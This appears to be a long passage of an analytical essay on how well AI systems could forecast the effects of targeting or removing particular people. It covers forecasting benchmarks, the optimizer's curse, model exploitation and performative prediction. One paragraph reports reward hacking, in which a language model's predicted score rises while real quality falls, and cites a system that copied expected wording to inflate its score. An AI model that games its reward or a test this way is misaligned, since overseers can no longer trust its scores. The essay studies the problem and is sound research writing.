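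The trials provide much less evidence about removal, because the best person to start a cascade may not be the one whose absence would stop it. In Granovetter's crowd with a gap at threshold 1, the riot stops at one person, but all 99 bystanders are equally good seeds. If an agitator persuades even the person with threshold 99 to join, there are two rioters, the people with threshold 2 follow, and soon everybody is rioting. In his crowd without the gap, removing the person with threshold 1 prevents almost the whole riot, while removing the person with threshold 99 prevents only that person from rioting.

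The opposite can happen when a network has several routes through it. If two people in a village each know everyone, either would be an excellent seed, but if the village lost one, news would still reach everybody through the other. A trial that measured how well each person spread news would greatly overstate the effect of removing one.

A person's position in a network also seems to matter differently for spreading something through the network than for breaking it up. In Honduras, the most central villagers were no better than random ones at spreading vitamins or chlorine. But when Yang and colleagues broke up networks on a computer, deleting the best-connected nodes worked far better than deleting random ones. A planner could not infer from the Honduran result that a network can safely lose its central people, or from the computer result that they are the best people to persuade.

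People's motives differ too, because nobody in a seeding trial is trying to make the planner fail. The villagers had no reason to stop vitamins from spreading, and the seeds had agreed to help. But members of a group that has lost someone often want to undo the damage. N3's associates did this by switching from trucks to cars, and some followers of banned accounts moved to other sites.

Papamichalis, Forastiere and colleagues (2025) report in *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks* that even a programme meant to help people can change the network it relies on. If a planner maps a village, teaches some of its people and then uses the same map to choose the next seeds, the map may already be out of date. No seeding trial has measured how a network changes after it loses a member.

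## How well AI systems forecast what people and groups will do

A planner with no earlier trial to rely on could ask for a forecast from a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text. Much of that text describes how people behave, so the system learns a social model whose rules nobody wrote down.

The simplest way to forecast with a language model is to ask it for a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives many models the same instructions so that it can compare them. Each model is told to act as a professional forecaster in a job interview. It is given a question, some background, the exact conditions for a yes, a summary of recent news and the date. Before answering, it has to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario each for a no and a yes. Metaculus also tells it that good forecasters lean towards the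 status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most news questions, but it may be less useful for predicting the effects of targeting a person, which is an attempt to upset the status quo.

A researcher can also have the model play individual people. To forecast whether an advertisement will change opinions, she might describe a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio, show the model the advertisement, and record its answer in the nurse's role. She repeats this for a few thousand invented people, half of whom see no advertisement. The difference between the two groups' average answers is her forecast of the average effect.

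A more ambitious method lets the simulated people interact. According to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026), 25 agents in an early experiment organised social events and formed relationships, and a later experiment simulated a million users of platforms like Reddit and X. To forecast what would follow Maria's departure, a planner could describe her office of thirty to the model, simulate the office many times both with and without her, and compare the results.

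### One intervention from input to forecast

Nobody can observe a real office both with and without Maria, but a simulator can replay the same situation both ways. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used this to test 24 language models. Some of their questions concerned vaccination campaigns in Starsim, a program that simulates how a disease spreads from person to person. They worked like this:

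1. Starsim runs an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people for 20 days. In the mildest of four versions, each infected person would at first infect about 1.8 others.
2. The language model reads a report giving the disease's parameters, the total number of infections at five-day intervals, and the number of people infectious on day 20.
3. The question adds one sentence. On day 21, a share of the population (25%, 50% or 90%) receives a vaccine that cuts the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%.
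4. The model forecasts how many more people will catch the disease by day 40 or day 60. It gives five numbers, from one that it thinks the total has a 10% chance of staying below to one with a 90% chance.
5. Starsim replays the epidemic 1,000 times from day 20 with the vaccine, and the researchers compare the results with the model's five numbers.

A forecaster can work out the direction with a little arithmetic. If half the people in the mildest epidemic have the vaccine, each infected person infects about

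1.8 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

others, even before allowing for people who are already immune, so the outbreak shrinks. If only a quarter have it, the figure is about 1.37 and the outbreak can keep growing. The number of infections is harder to forecast, because it depends on how quickly this happens.

All 23 models that answered every question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. The baseline's average error score was 2.86, while the models averaged 1.08 when a quarter of the people had the vaccine and 0.34 when 90% did. More capable models were generally more accurate. But when there was no vaccine, only 7 of the 24 models beat a forecast from standard epidemic equations that used the same report. Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could, so the models might do better at higher settings.

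The disease's parameters were in the report, but nobody can give a planner the equivalent for an office. The models had no such information in Freeciv, a strategy game in which five civilisations compete. Lee and colleagues asked the models for a forecast, revealed one true fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again. When the fact made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move, and on average their revised forecasts were no more accurate than their first ones. None of the models was as accurate as a simple average of what had happened in other games.

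### Forecasting real events

Most evidence about AI forecasting comes from questions about the news. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Nobody can improve their expected score by stating a probability they do not believe.

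In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead of the best language model, which scored 0.101, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 points, or about a year of AI progress. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

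The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so they answered different questions from the newer AI systems, and the institute has to adjust for how hard the questions were. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this compares improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

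A more important objection for a planner is that entrants see the market's current probability on market questions, so a system can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 entrants, found none that had demonstrably beaten the market probability it was shown. For a secret plan to remove somebody, there would be no market probability to copy and no news coverage to summarise.

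Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving professional forecasters and AI systems ("bots") the same questions in the same season. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

Zero means the two did equally well. The table gives the average for the best bots as a team, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

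| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If every question had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 would mean about 0.3% less. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026. Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in August, including first, although he works with a company that makes a forecasting bot.

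An AI planner can forecast ordinary news about as well as very good human forecasters. In a typical question, Metaculus asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Matching experts is less useful where the experts forecast badly, and many of them expected violence in Mexico to rise after El Mencho's death.

An AI system can also score well on yes-or-no questions while making large errors about quantities. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave language models the early part of 50 simulated epidemics, in which cases rose faster and faster until a public health measure brought them down. More capable models made worse forecasts of the number of cases (a rank correlation of −0.62), because they extended the growth further. When cases rose linearly before the drop, more capable models did better (+0.61). One model's answer about Brazilian prices in the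 late 1980s included the possibility that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

A cascade also grows rapidly and eventually stops. But this weakness depends on what the model knows. When Merrill and colleagues told the models which country's COVID-19 cases they were looking at, the more capable ones did better again. In the later Freeciv tests, the forecasts were too low instead. At the longest range, more than half of the outcomes exceeded a level that the models gave them only a 25% chance of exceeding. So a planner could not fix the problem just by lowering every forecast.

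### Forecasting what an action would change

A planner has to forecast what an action would cause, which is harder than forecasting what will happen. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones. "If Maria leaves, will the client leave?" is a conditional question, and even an accurate answer to it can be a very poor guide to action.

Suppose 30% of offices are in trouble. In those, the most useful employee leaves half the time, and the largest client leaves 60% of the time whether or not she does. In healthy offices, both figures are 10%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would give the client a 44% chance of leaving if the employee has left and 20% if she has stayed. Her departure is evidence that the office is in trouble, but it has no effect on the client. If a rival relied on the 44% figure and hired her away from a healthy office,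 the client would still have a 10% chance of leaving.

A model that learns from text and records could easily make this mistake, because they mostly describe departures that planners did not arrange. Tests of other kinds of forecasting model suggest that the danger is real. Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, studied models trained on tables and time series, and found that how accurately a model forecast sales did not indicate how accurately it estimated the effect of price on sales. Giving the table models more context improved their forecasts but not their estimates of that effect. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested time-series models on two physical systems with randomly set controls, and found that the models underestimated the response to a change by a factor of two to five.

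Language models may do better, since they can reason in words about why a client would leave. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions in November 2026. The experts would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

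### Average effects

AI systems are good at forecasting the average effect of a treatment on many people. In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). Its predictions of 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, matching or exceeding the accuracy of human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data, the correlation was 0.90.

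Forecasts can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If the real effects of three messages are 2, 4 and 6 percentage points and the forecasts are 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is perfect but every forecast is double the real effect. GPT-4's predictions systematically overestimated the effects. It could therefore help a campaign choose between messages but overstate how many people the best one would persuade.

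Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, directly tested forecasts of effect size. She gave newer models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies, and used only results that came out after each model's training data ended. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials. The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. For something that half of people do, such as buying a product, that is less than three percentage points.

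Many of the real effects were also small, so a fair baseline is to predict no effect every time. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.0213, compared with 0.0400 for that baseline, so its typical error was 73% as large (√(0.0213/0.0400)). Part of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the trials. The models' uncertainty ranges were also well calibrated for five of the six models, with between 75% and 83% of results falling inside ranges that should have contained 80%.

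These results would be good news for a health agency, and they go beyond predicting the direction of an effect. However, researchers who register a detailed plan are often testing something well understood, and Vivalt notes that such studies may be the easiest to forecast. Accuracy also seems to fall as the question becomes more specific. In a replication of 154 psychology experiments summarised in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions. A main effect is, for example, whether a message increases donations. An interaction is whether the message works better on one kind of person than another, which somebody choosing whom to target needs to know.

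### One named person

A model might correctly forecast that 60 of 100 officials will accept an offer without being able to predict which 60. If a plan depends on one particular official, a forecast that she will accept has a 40% chance of being wrong.

In the best-known attempt to simulate particular people, Park and colleagues (2024) built AI agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents reproduced the participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80% of her answers, her agent would match about 68% (0.85 × 0.80). If a plan needed five independent forecasts, each with a 68% chance of being right, all five would be right only about 15% of the time.

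Later tests of digital twins (simulations of particular individuals) were less encouraging. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes on a panel of Americans and on twins built from extensive data about them. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2. If answers follow a bell curve, a forecaster with that correlation would correctly pick which of two people will score higher 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The detailed data helped the twins capture differences between people, but did little to improve predictions of exact answers or of the population's average.

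The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Park and colleagues counted matching answers to survey questions, many of which concern stable attitudes and have an answer that most people give. The correlation measures how well the twins predict who will differ from the average and in which direction, and responses to new experiments are harder to predict than answers to familiar questions. A planner has an even harder task, because what a person says in an interview may reveal little about what she will do after her closest colleague loses his job.

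More training helps models predict the behavior of groups, at least. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies that weren't in the training data, their best model's predictions moved substantially closer to the distribution of human answers. A distribution describes how many people give each answer, so this improvement doesn't show that the model can predict what a particular person will answer.

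### Simulated societies

Simulated societies need stricter tests than simulated individuals, because a small error about one agent can affect all the others. In a 2025 review, Larooij and Törnberg found that researchers had mostly validated these simulations poorly. Many studies relied on whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable. Larooij and Törnberg thought that language models might make the old problems of social simulation worse, partly because it is hard to see why an agent acts as it does.

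A simulation can match the records of a real group and still be wrong about what happens when someone is removed. Two simulations of Maria's office could reproduce equally well how many messages people send each day and how quickly news reaches everybody while she is there, but give opposite forecasts of what happens when she leaves. In one, her colleagues would ask each other, and in the other they would wait for her to come back. Only evidence from a time when she or somebody like her was absent could show which is right.

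Comparing language-model agents with people in network experiments is more informative. In cooperation games, where each player can give up some of her own payoff to benefit her neighbours, people tend to cooperate more when they keep the same neighbours than when their partners keep changing. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents do not reproduce this pattern. Individual agents may give humanlike answers and still respond wrongly to the structure of the network, and a planner who removes a central person is trying to change that structure.

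None of these tests required an AI system to forecast what would happen after one particular person was removed or persuaded. The closest case is the algorithm that chose peer leaders for young homeless people, but the trial did not score its forecasts. A proper test would record forecasts for many cases in advance, including cases where the person stayed in place. Old cases are unsuitable because a model's training data may include the outcomes. Vivalt could avoid this problem by using new trials, which appear every month, but suitable removals are rare. Jones and Olken found only 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents over a 55-year period.

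### What better data could fix

An optimist could reasonably answer that these systems work with very little information. A planner with access to private messages, phone records and calendars would know far more about an office than any interview reveals, and could update its forecasts every hour.

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, tested this hope. It used an American study that had followed about 4,200 families since the birth of a child and collected nearly 13,000 variables. Using data up to age 9, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15. Even the best forecasts explained only about a fifth of the variation in school grades and material hardship (R² of about 0.2), and about 5% for the other outcomes, which included eviction and a parent's loss of a job. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical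 error by 11%, and an R² of 0.05 reduces it by 3%. The best models were only slightly better than a simple one with four variables.

The error of such a forecast has two parts:

expected squared error = Var(Y | X) + E[(f(X) − g(X))²]

Y is the outcome and X is everything the forecaster knows about a person. f(X) is the true average outcome for people with the same X, and g(X) is the model's estimate of it. The first term is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Adding more families does not reduce it, though learning new things about each family might. Even a perfect description of a family when the child is 9 would leave out later events, such as a factory closing when she is 13. The second term is learning error, which shrinks when the model has more cases to learn from or a better method.

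Richer data can make predictions much more accurate. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) used language models to analyse short essays that children had written at age 11 about their future. Together with genetic data and teachers' assessments, the essays helped to explain 38% of the differences in how far the children eventually went in education. A simple model like the one in the Fragile Families Challenge again had little predictive power, so the Challenge's poor result was probably due in part to what the study had measured. Still, with an R² of 0.38, the typical error is 79% of what it would be if one predicted the average for every child. Education is also a cumulative outcome, which may make it easier to predict than a sudden one such as eviction.

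The errors in a person-targeted plan differ in how much better data could reduce them.

| Source of error | Could better data reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Ties the planner can't see, such as the cousins in the two groups | Yes, if private records show who is in contact |
| A map that is out of date | Yes, if new records arrive quickly |
| The average effect of a common action | Yes, especially with randomised trials |
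| The effect of a rare action, such as removing a president | Slowly, because there are few cases and planners don't choose targets at random |
| How someone will behave in a position she has never held | Partly, from people in similar positions |
| Outside events that have not happened yet | Very little |

Private records could help most with mapping the network. Phone records could reveal people missing from the map, but they are less able to show how strongly friends influence each other, which changed the choice of key player in the school study. If two colleagues resign in the same month, one may have persuaded the other, or both may have disliked the new manager. A company could distinguish influence from a shared cause by experimenting on its users or staff, and an AI system that talks to millions of people could run such trials cheaply. The trials would provide the most evidence about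 small, common actions such as sending a message, and very little about killing or dismissing somebody.

People can also make the records less useful, as the traffickers in Operation Cicala did by using code words and changing phones. Employees who learn that an AI system reads their messages might discuss anything important in person, and the system would then have the least information about the people with the most to hide.

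The best argument for optimism is rapid progress. On Metaculus's questions, the gap between bots and professionals almost disappeared within about a year. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year, and it solved one of these famous mathematical problems. Present error rates are therefore a poor guide to what these systems will achieve in a few years. Some of the improvement will carry over to forecasts of what people will do, but better reasoning cannot reveal how a chance event will turn out. In Martin and colleagues' simulations of Twitter cascades, even a forecaster who knew everything except how chance would turn out made errors.

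## Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Forecasting errors do more harm when a planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest forecast. A plan is more likely to come top if its forecast is too high, so the chosen plan tends to look better than it is. The same can happen when decision-makers choose among advisers, as with the optimistic forecast for Iran. A planner should therefore trust a forecast less after choosing a plan because of it.

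### Selecting for error

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint, because choosing the highest estimate also favors options whose value has been overestimated. This happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is really best. If v is an estimate and μ a true value, then

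μₖ − vₖ ≤ μₘ − vₘ

The left side is the planner's surprise, or how much better the chosen option turns out than its estimate. It can't exceed the right side, because option k has the higher estimate and option m has the higher true value. The estimate for m is unbiased, so the right side averages zero over many repetitions, and the average surprise must be zero or negative. It is zero only if the planner always picks the best option.

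Bidders at auctions face a similar problem, the winner's curse, because whoever overestimates an item most tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the average winning bid was $10.01. In another experiment it cites, groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made money.

For a larger example, imagine an AI planner that compares 100 possible actions. Their true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so half of them would do harm. The errors in the planner's model average zero, with a standard deviation of 2. Each estimate is a true effect plus an error, so the estimates have a standard deviation of

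√(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24

The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking action has an estimate of about 2.51 × 2.24 ≈ 5.6. But real differences between the actions account for only a fifth of the variance in the estimates, so the action's true value is on average only a fifth of its estimate, or about 1.1. Roughly one time in nine, the action does harm.

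| Actions compared | Estimate for the best-looking one | Its true effect, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

Comparing 1,000 actions instead of 10 roughly doubles the true effect of the chosen action, but it also roughly doubles the disappointment, from 2.8 to 5.8.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the planner too optimistic but doesn't make the choice a bad one. In this example, picking the highest estimate is the best the planner can do, because all the estimates are equally unreliable. The chosen action is worth 1.1, compared with 0 for a random choice and 2.5 for a choice made with perfect knowledge.

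Gelman also describes how the problem affects plans that include later decisions. Suppose a planner will have to choose between two equally good actions at some stage. If the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 1, it will overrate the action it picks by about 0.56 on average. If a plan has five such stages and their effects add up, the planner will overrate the plan by about 2.8 on average. The errors do not cancel out, because they tend to favour the plan at every stage.

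### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner would have expected before making it. For bell curves, this means moving the estimate towards the average effect of similar actions, which statisticians call shrinkage:

corrected estimate = average + w × (estimate − average)

w = σ²(effects) / (σ²(effects) + σ²(errors))

Here σ(effects) is the standard deviation of the true effects and σ(errors) is that of the planner's errors. In the example, w is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the estimate of 5.6 becomes 1.1, which is correct on average.

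The correction works only if the planner knows how large its errors are. The next table shows what happens in the same example if the planner misjudges their size.

| What the planner thinks its errors' standard deviation is | w | Corrected estimate | True effect, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.20 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

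The planner can't work out the size of its errors from its estimates alone. The estimates have a standard deviation of 2.24, but they would also have that spread if the real effects had a standard deviation of 2 and the errors only 1. In that case, the best-looking action really would be worth about 4.5. The planner can tell which case it is in only by comparing its estimates with actual outcomes.

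The planner also needs to know the average effect of similar actions. If the 100 actions had a true average effect of −1 and the planner assumed 0, it would forecast an effect of 0.9 for the action that looked best, but the actual effect would be 0.1.

When some estimates are less reliable than others, shrinkage can change which action ranks first. Suppose a planner estimates the effect of a well-tested message at 3, with a standard error of 0.5, and that of removing a particular person at 6, with a standard error of 2. If the real effects of both kinds of action average zero, with a standard deviation of 1, the corrected estimates are 2.4 for the message and 1.2 for the removal. Without the correction, the planner would choose the removal, whose estimate is higher but less reliable. *Decision System Engineering* adds that if the model is biased in favour of some options, choosing the highest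 estimate also favours the options that the bias inflates.

### Learning from records, then acting

A model that learns from records can be well calibrated and still be wrong about what an action would change, as in the example of offices in trouble. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) restates the general result that, without assumptions about what causes what, such records cannot guarantee any prediction about an intervention.

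Adding experiments to the training data may not be enough to solve the problem. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) describes tests in artificial worlds where one quantity raised another even though the two were negatively correlated. As the experimenters increased the share of experimental data in a language model's training from none to all, its accuracy about the direction of the effect fell from 50% to as low as 20%, then ended at 40%. Larger models trained on richer data may do better, but they would have to learn to give experiments priority over observational data when the two conflict.

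A planner could also run its own experiment on simulated people. According to *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), such an experiment is really an observational study, because a language model fills in whatever the description of a person leaves out, and the intervention influences what it fills in. If Maria's description includes an offer from a rival, the model may portray her as ambitious and restless, since people who get such offers often are. She then differs in character from the Maria without an offer, so comparing the two mixes the effect of the offer with the effect of that difference.

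A plan can disappoint even when the simulated answers behind it are realistic. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared simulations with the results of 11 interventions on 59,508 people in 62 countries, and concluded that realistic answers do not show that the estimated effects are accurate. One suggested reason is that participants draw on experiences that the text of an experiment doesn't mention.

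### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

Some AI systems learn a model of their surroundings and search for plans inside it. Researchers have found that these systems often settle on plans that succeed in the model only because the model is wrong, a problem called model exploitation. In one task, a simulated robot has to get a ball into a cup. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) reports that the planner often tried to push the ball through the bottom of the cup. The planner searched for the highest score and found the model's errors without being designed to, because some physically impossible actions scored highest in the model.

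Unlike the random errors in the example of 100 actions, this kind of error may not shrink as data accumulate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which an outcome improves steadily as a dose rises to 99% of the maximum, then falls to zero. A planner with unlimited data fits a straight line to it. The line seems very accurate, with a typical error of less than 6% of the best possible outcome. But it keeps rising where the outcome falls, so the planner chooses the full dose, expects 99.5% of the best outcome, and gets zero.

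Bastani and colleagues also studied how such planning is used to match refugees to places where they are likely to find work. They built artificial data for 43 places, closely resembling American records, in which no way of matching people could raise employment. The usual method still produced estimated gains of around 60%, even though the models were accurate and well calibrated and the past placements were random. Published studies had reported gains of 22–75%. After being told of the problem, one of the research teams has since shown that its matching does bring gains, using a method that doesn't rely on a model to predict what would have happened under different placements.

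Researchers usually evaluate a plan with a model similar to the one used to choose it. In a leading management journal, Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers that reported improvements from data-driven decisions, and 53 of them used this method. Bastani and colleagues also prove that a second model trained on separate data may not help, because it can have the same biases as the first. An AI planner that checks a plan by running another simulation could therefore repeat the original error.

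*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem as a ranking error: the model puts one plan ahead of another when the second is really better. Apart from trivial exceptions, such errors are unavoidable if the planner has a wide enough range of plans to choose from. Small ranking errors may not matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look without risking large ones. Suppose each step of a plan earns between 0 and 1 point, and the model's probabilities for the next step are never off by more than δ. To rule out cases where the model prefers one plan by more than a point and reality favours the other by more than a point, the planner can effectively look ahead no more than

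H = 1 + 1/√δ

steps. If the probabilities are off by up to 4 percentage points, H is six steps, and at 25 points it is three. This is a worst case, and many models will do better. But accuracy has to improve a great deal to lengthen the horizon: an error of 1 point still allows only 11 steps.

Short plans with frequent checks can work well. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a planner's predicted scores stayed close to its actual scores when it had to swing up a simulated pendulum, probably because it looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

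Developers of language models have studied a similar problem in detail. They often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. In a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, summarised in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a fixed "gold" model stood in for the human judges, so the researchers always knew the true score. As training changed the language model further, the true score rose and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the predicted score keeps improving after real quality starts to fall. Retraining the reward model with new human judgments slows this, but each round helps less than the last.

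The decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model which overrates everything by the same amount still ranks everything correctly. Errors do damage when they favour particular behaviour. In one case the paper cites, changing a prompt raised a system's score for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system copied the expected wording, but the system became no better at identifying defects. Similarly, if a social model underestimates how well groups replace people, a search for the most effective plan will tend to select plans that remove people.

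### When people react to the forecast

A prediction about people can change what they do. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make the predicted outcome less likely. In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and make it busier.

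The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Imagine that Maria's colleagues hear a forecast that their largest client will leave with probability p. They try harder to keep the client, so the real probability becomes

0.8 − 0.6p

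A forecast of 80% would lower the probability to 32%, but a forecast of 50% would be correct. The forecaster could find this figure by trial and error. If she started at 80% and always switched to the latest observed rate, her forecasts would go to 32%, 61% and 44%, and eventually settle at 50%. If the colleagues reacted twice as strongly, the forecasts would swing more and more widely. Perdomo et al. prove more generally that, under certain conditions, repeatedly retraining a model on people's new behaviour settles down if they react weakly enough, but otherwise it may not.

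The 1954 argument also requires the reaction to change smoothly as the forecast changes. Suppose the manager ignores any forecast up to 50%, which leaves the client 70% likely to leave, but responds to anything higher with a rescue effort that cuts that chance to 20%. Then no forecast can be right. Groups can also change their behavior abruptly, as Granovetter's crowds did.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who varies her forecasts at random can be calibrated even then. She could say 50% three times in five and very slightly more than 50% otherwise, and the client would leave

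0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%

of the time. Her forecasts would be calibrated but almost useless, since she would say practically the same thing every time. To find such forecasts in general, a forecaster must also issue many of them and watch what happens, and halving the error takes about four times as many.

Even if the planner keeps its forecast secret, people can still react to its action. Colleagues who see someone dismissed may guess the reason and become more careful. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares model exploitation to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a policy based on a model of past behaviour can fail once people adapt to the policy. A planner that used the same method twice would be relying on records of how people behaved before they had seen it used.

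Power can also make a planner look more accurate than it is. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning what people will do from steering them towards what the model predicts. The CIA's forecast about Maduro's loyalists may have benefited from steering, since it helped persuade Trump to back one of them. A planner with a good record might therefore be worse at predicting than it appears, and do worse where it has less power.

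### How a planner could earn confidence

To justify confidence in a plan, a planner needs a record of scored forecasts for similar actions. The record should cover plans the planner chose, because its forecasts for those will be less accurate than its forecasts in general.

The precision of the correction depends heavily on how many forecasts have been scored. In the example of 100 actions, the planner needed to know that its errors had a standard deviation of 2. If it had estimated this from only five scored forecasts, the 95% range would run from about 1.2 to 4.9, and the corrected value of the best-looking action could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.2. With fifty scored forecasts, the range for the corrected value would narrow to 0.8 to 1.5.

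Messages are well suited to this kind of testing. A health agency could try 100 messages on small random groups, choose the most successful, and test it again on new people. The first result will probably be too high, but the second will be right on average, because good luck in the first test does not carry over. If the message fails, the agency can stop sending it.

Organisations that run many experiments can also correct the first result directly. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, developed at Meta. Such methods use earlier experiments to estimate how much real effects vary, and can go wrong if those experiments are a poor guide. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections and found that none was best for every purpose. Even with randomised trials, the right correction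 depends on how much the options really differ. The uncorrected estimate worked best when they differed greatly, but when they were nearly equal, it was better to choose with one part of the data and evaluate with another.

Engineers who train robots use a similar cycle of trial and correction. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends collecting new real-world data and retraining the model when a planner exploits a mistake in it. These trials can fail many times without much harm, as when a robot drops a ball.

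Removing a person allows very little learning by trial and error. Similar cases are few, and in each one ordinary variation can hide the effect, as it did after the deaths of national leaders. The planner also cannot undo the action and try something else. A company might reinstate an engineer it had dismissed, but her colleagues would remember what happened.

Serious but common actions fall between these extremes. A company with thousands of offices could learn how much business an office loses on average when a well-connected employee leaves, but that average would be a weak guide to how much Maria's office would lose.

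### Would a capable AI correct for this?

These problems are well documented, so a capable AI would know about them and could adjust its forecasts, and it might well do so more consistently than people. Only five of the 53 papers that Bastani and colleagues criticised had corrected for the winner's curse at all. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that if a planner has correct beliefs about the true effects and about its own errors, shrinkage removes the average disappointment and never leads to worse choices on average.

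However, a planner who knows the formula still needs the numbers that go into it. Readers of an online article, *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, disagreed about whether a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would escape the problem. One hoped it would be less affected than a human. Another expected the problem to be about as serious, because the world will always be more complicated than any model of it.

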